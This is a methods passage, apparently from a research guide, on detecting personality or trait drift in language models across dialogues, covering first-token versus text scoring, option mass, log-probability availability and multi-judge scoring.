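*DRIFTLENS* (2026), a study of assistants that remember facts about their users, also checks that its measure can detect drift. It compares its main condition with meaningless text, which should cause no drift, and with major life events, which are known to cause a lot. In a personality study, the researcher could tell the model partway through the dialogue to adopt a very different character. If the scores don't change after that, stable scores in the main experiment are weak evidence that the model's personality is stable.

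Finally, the procedure should cover many dialogues. First-token scoring can measure the change in one dialogue almost exactly, but it doesn't show how the next one will turn out. If the true change varies between dialogues with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average over 20 dialogues has a standard error of 0.11 points, however precisely the researcher scores each one.

### How to interpret agreement and disagreement

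In the table below, a score "moves" if it changes by more than sampling error and by more than it does in the neutral dialogue. Option mass is "high" if it is above a minimum set in advance, such as 0.975.

| First-token score | Text score | Option mass | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | Moves the same way | High at both turns | The answers changed |
| Moves | Steady | Low at one or both turns | Format shift |
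| Moves | Steady | High at both turns | Greedy decoding or too few replies |
| Steady | Moves | Low at one or both turns | The answers changed in replies that open with words |
| Steady | Moves | High at both turns | Parsing error, chance or a greedy answer near a tie |
| Steady | Steady | High at both turns | No detectable change in the answers |

When both scores move together, the researcher can conclude that the model's answers have changed, but not yet that the trait has. Opposite movements in the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed means suggest a change in the trait, while movement in the same direction suggests a change in response bias. If only one mean moves, the formulas split the change equally between the two. For example, a rise of 0.4 in the forward-keyed mean alone counts as 0.2 points of trait and 0.2 of bias. Both may have changed, but the reverse-keyed answers may instead have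 reached the end of the scale, or the two sets of items may not measure quite the same thing.

When only the first-token score changes, the researcher should first check the option mass. If it is low at either turn, the researcher should report a format shift and base any claim about drift on the text. If it is high at both turns, the text score should come to match the first-token score as more replies are sampled. A gap that remains after many samples at temperature 1 suggests a mistake, such as reading the wrong token or misreading the replies.

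When only the text score changes, a low option mass is again a reason to trust the text score. If the option mass is high, the researcher should read the replies, because the parser may be failing on a new phrasing or the model may be starting with one digit and then changing its answer.

If neither score changes, researchers should report the smallest change their study could have detected. The result also applies only to the model's answers, and its behavior may still have changed. In the study by Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, observers saw the model's persona fade while its self-reports stayed the same.

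### When the provider returns no probabilities

Some models return only text, without token probabilities. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes the error "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" for the GPT-5 series. Another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, reports that both models returned log-probabilities with reasoning switched off, but returned an empty list when the user enforced a JSON format. If this still happens, a researcher who needs log-probabilities may have to ask for a bare digit instead of enforcing JSON. Both reports come from users and concern older models, so it is worth testing the current interface before designing a study.

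Text alone is often enough for a trait score, because a trait score averages several items. Suppose ten items all shift by 0.25 points, with the same spread of answers as in the second case. If the errors are independent, the average shift is about 3.9 standard errors with 10 replies per item at each turn, and about 6.8 with 30. The number of replies matters more when the study reports changes in single items.

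The researcher can also estimate the option mass from the text by counting how many sampled replies open with an option. If this share falls during the dialogue, the format has shifted, and the researcher needs to check the parser on the later replies. The estimate is rough, because even if all 30 replies open with a digit, the true share of other openings could be as high as about 10%.

Open replies require more caution because a judge has to score them. Ding and colleagues extended their test to 57 coding sessions and had five models judge the replies. The average change was positive under some judges and negative under others, and the combined ratings of two of the judges showed no clear change. The judges' ratings agreed better on which models changed most. Studies of open replies should therefore use several judges, report each judge's results separately, and not claim drift if its direction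 depends on the judge.

Identical replies don't rule out a small change. If a model answers 2 in all 30 replies at both turns, its probability of answering 3 could still have risen from almost zero to nearly 10%, which would shift its expected answer by up to 0.1 points. The researcher can conclude only that any change was probably no larger than that.
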